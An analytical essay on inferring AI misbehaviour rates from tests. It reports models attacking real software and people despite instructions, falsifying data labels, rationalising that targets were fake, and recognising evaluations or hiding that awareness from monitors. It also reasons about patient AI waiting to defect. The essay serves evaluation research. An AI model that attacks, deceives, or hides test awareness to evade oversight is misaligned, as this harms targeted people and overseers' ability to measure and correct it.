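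A follow-up experiment isolated one factor of the hazard, the chance of acting on an opening. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the task many times from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. Replaying measures this chance much better than waiting can, because every replay offers the same opening. But the result applies only to that opening, and it doesn't show how often agents reach such a point in ordinary work.

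Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it, again with the classifiers off, on a simulated version of the problem with no access to live systems. AISI published the results in late September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. OpenAI's system card, from earlier that month, gives a lower figure for Astra in AISI's pre-release testing, 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. Neither OpenAI nor Help Net Security explains the difference.

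According to OpenAI, when AISI reworded the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the count fell from 60 of 499 to 2 of 500, about a thirtyfold drop in the rate. It would therefore be hard to give a single rate of misbehaviour for Astra without specifying the instructions, the task and the tools.

Even the ranking of models by how often they misbehave depends on the test. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target in the surrounding software. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra misbehaved more than four times as often as Sol.

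### Impatient systems, or only the impatient ones

These results may mean that present systems act as soon as they see an opening rather than waiting for a better one. The attacks were unlikely to succeed. A patient AI would be unlikely to post malicious code where a maintainer would see it, and it would not ask for permission, as Astra often did before attacking. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Systems like this reveal themselves early and often, so developers can count their failures and forecast more. If every disposition to defect were like this, the methods above would work fairly well.

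The other reading is that tests can only catch impatient systems. Suppose that of 100 models, 20 are impatient, 10 are patient and 70 are harmless. Testers catch the 20 impatient models and withdraw them. All the models they caught were impatient, but that would also be true if no patient models existed. Patient models now make up 12.5% of the remaining 80, up from 10% of the original 100.

The evidence favours impatience in the models that misbehaved. Mythos 5 repeatedly took a bad gamble from the same starting point, which an AI waiting for a decisive opportunity would not do, though it might be more careful in another setting. The evidence hardly favours either patience or impatience in the models with clean results. GPT-5.5 showed no misbehaviour in AISI's simulations, which could mean that it respects limits, that it wasn't capable enough to try, or that it judged the opportunity too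 poor to take.

Testers could help separate these explanations by varying the opportunity. A strategic AI should attack more often as its odds of success improve and less often as its chance of getting caught rises, while a reckless one should respond much less to either. Neither AISI nor Anthropic appears to have published such a comparison for these attacks. The replay method would suit this comparison well, because testers can change the odds and keep everything else the same.

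Training makes it harder to infer the rate from tests. Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions, and Astra then did far better than Sol in OpenAI's tests. The improvement may be real. OpenAI built several of the tests after training had finished, which is some evidence that it is. But penalising visible failures would also favour a model that fails only when nobody is checking.

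### Tests that the model recognises

A model may behave differently because it suspects a test. The measured rate will be too low if a model disposed to defect behaves well until the test is over, and too high if a model attacks a target only because it believes the target is fake. AISI calls awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its September results.

AISI tried to separate these possibilities in its study of Mythos 5. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in July the agent had reasoned, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." It still seems to have concluded that the developers it targeted were part of the exercise. AISI later edited the summary from which the model resumed to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, according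 to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model often agreed that the attack would do harm and then carried on, or wrongly concluded that the target was simulated, and it never made the opposite error. AISI calls this motivated reasoning. This result weakens the excuse that the model attacked only because it sincerely believed nothing was real.

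With a patient AI, the danger is underestimating the rate. The following example shows how much less a test can reveal if the AI recognises it. Before testing, there is a 50% chance that the AI has the disposition to defect. If it does, it acts on half of the openings it believes are real, but behaves perfectly in any test it recognises. The table gives the chance that it has the disposition after it passes every test in a run.

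| Share of tests the AI recognises | After 20 clean tests | After 100 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | practically zero |
| 50% | 0.3% | practically zero |
| 90% | 26% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 48% | 38% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

The tests are still useful if the AI recognises half of them, but they become nearly useless at some recognition rate above 90%. Running more tests can make up for a high recognition rate only if each test has a separate chance of fooling the AI. If the AI recognises all of them by the same sign, such as an oddly tidy file system, running more of them adds no information.

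Measured rates of test recognition are well below 90%, but they count only recognition that models put into words. In OpenAI's replays of internal coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such awareness in 50.6% of samples when Astra reasoned at maximum effort. If these figures captured all recognition, clean test results would be strong evidence.

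A model could recognize tests much more often than its written reasoning shows. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and can do more without writing any. In one test, learning that a monitor would read its reasoning could lead the model to make it much shorter. When OpenAI left out the replays in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but that filter can't remove replays in which a model suspected a test without mentioning it.

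Apollo's own results show why a low rate may mean little. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. The larger sample revealed the rare falsifications, but it couldn't show whether Astra would falsify more labels if it never suspected a test. Apollo concluded that such low rates are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

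Each method can be less reliable if the AI detects or suspects a test. The rule of three counts every test as a full trial, but a test the AI recognises may not be a valid trial. Jones and colleagues' forecasts assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source, but a model that can tell them apart may have different elicitation probabilities for each. Importance sampling fails if the unsafe version and the original react differently to signs of a test. Quiet years in real use are less affected because the setting is real, but an AI that assumes someone is always watching may behave throughout as if it were being tested.

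Realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but they are hard to build. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, worked out who the human operator was and reconstructed some of the institute's research activities, despite countermeasures. OpenAI came closer to a realistic test by starting from real coding sessions. A model asked to pick the real continuation from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

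Testers can fake a coding session much more easily than a chance to take lasting control. If an AI would defect only when it could gain that much, a test can't reveal this unless the AI believes the opportunity is real, and testers can't offer it a real one.
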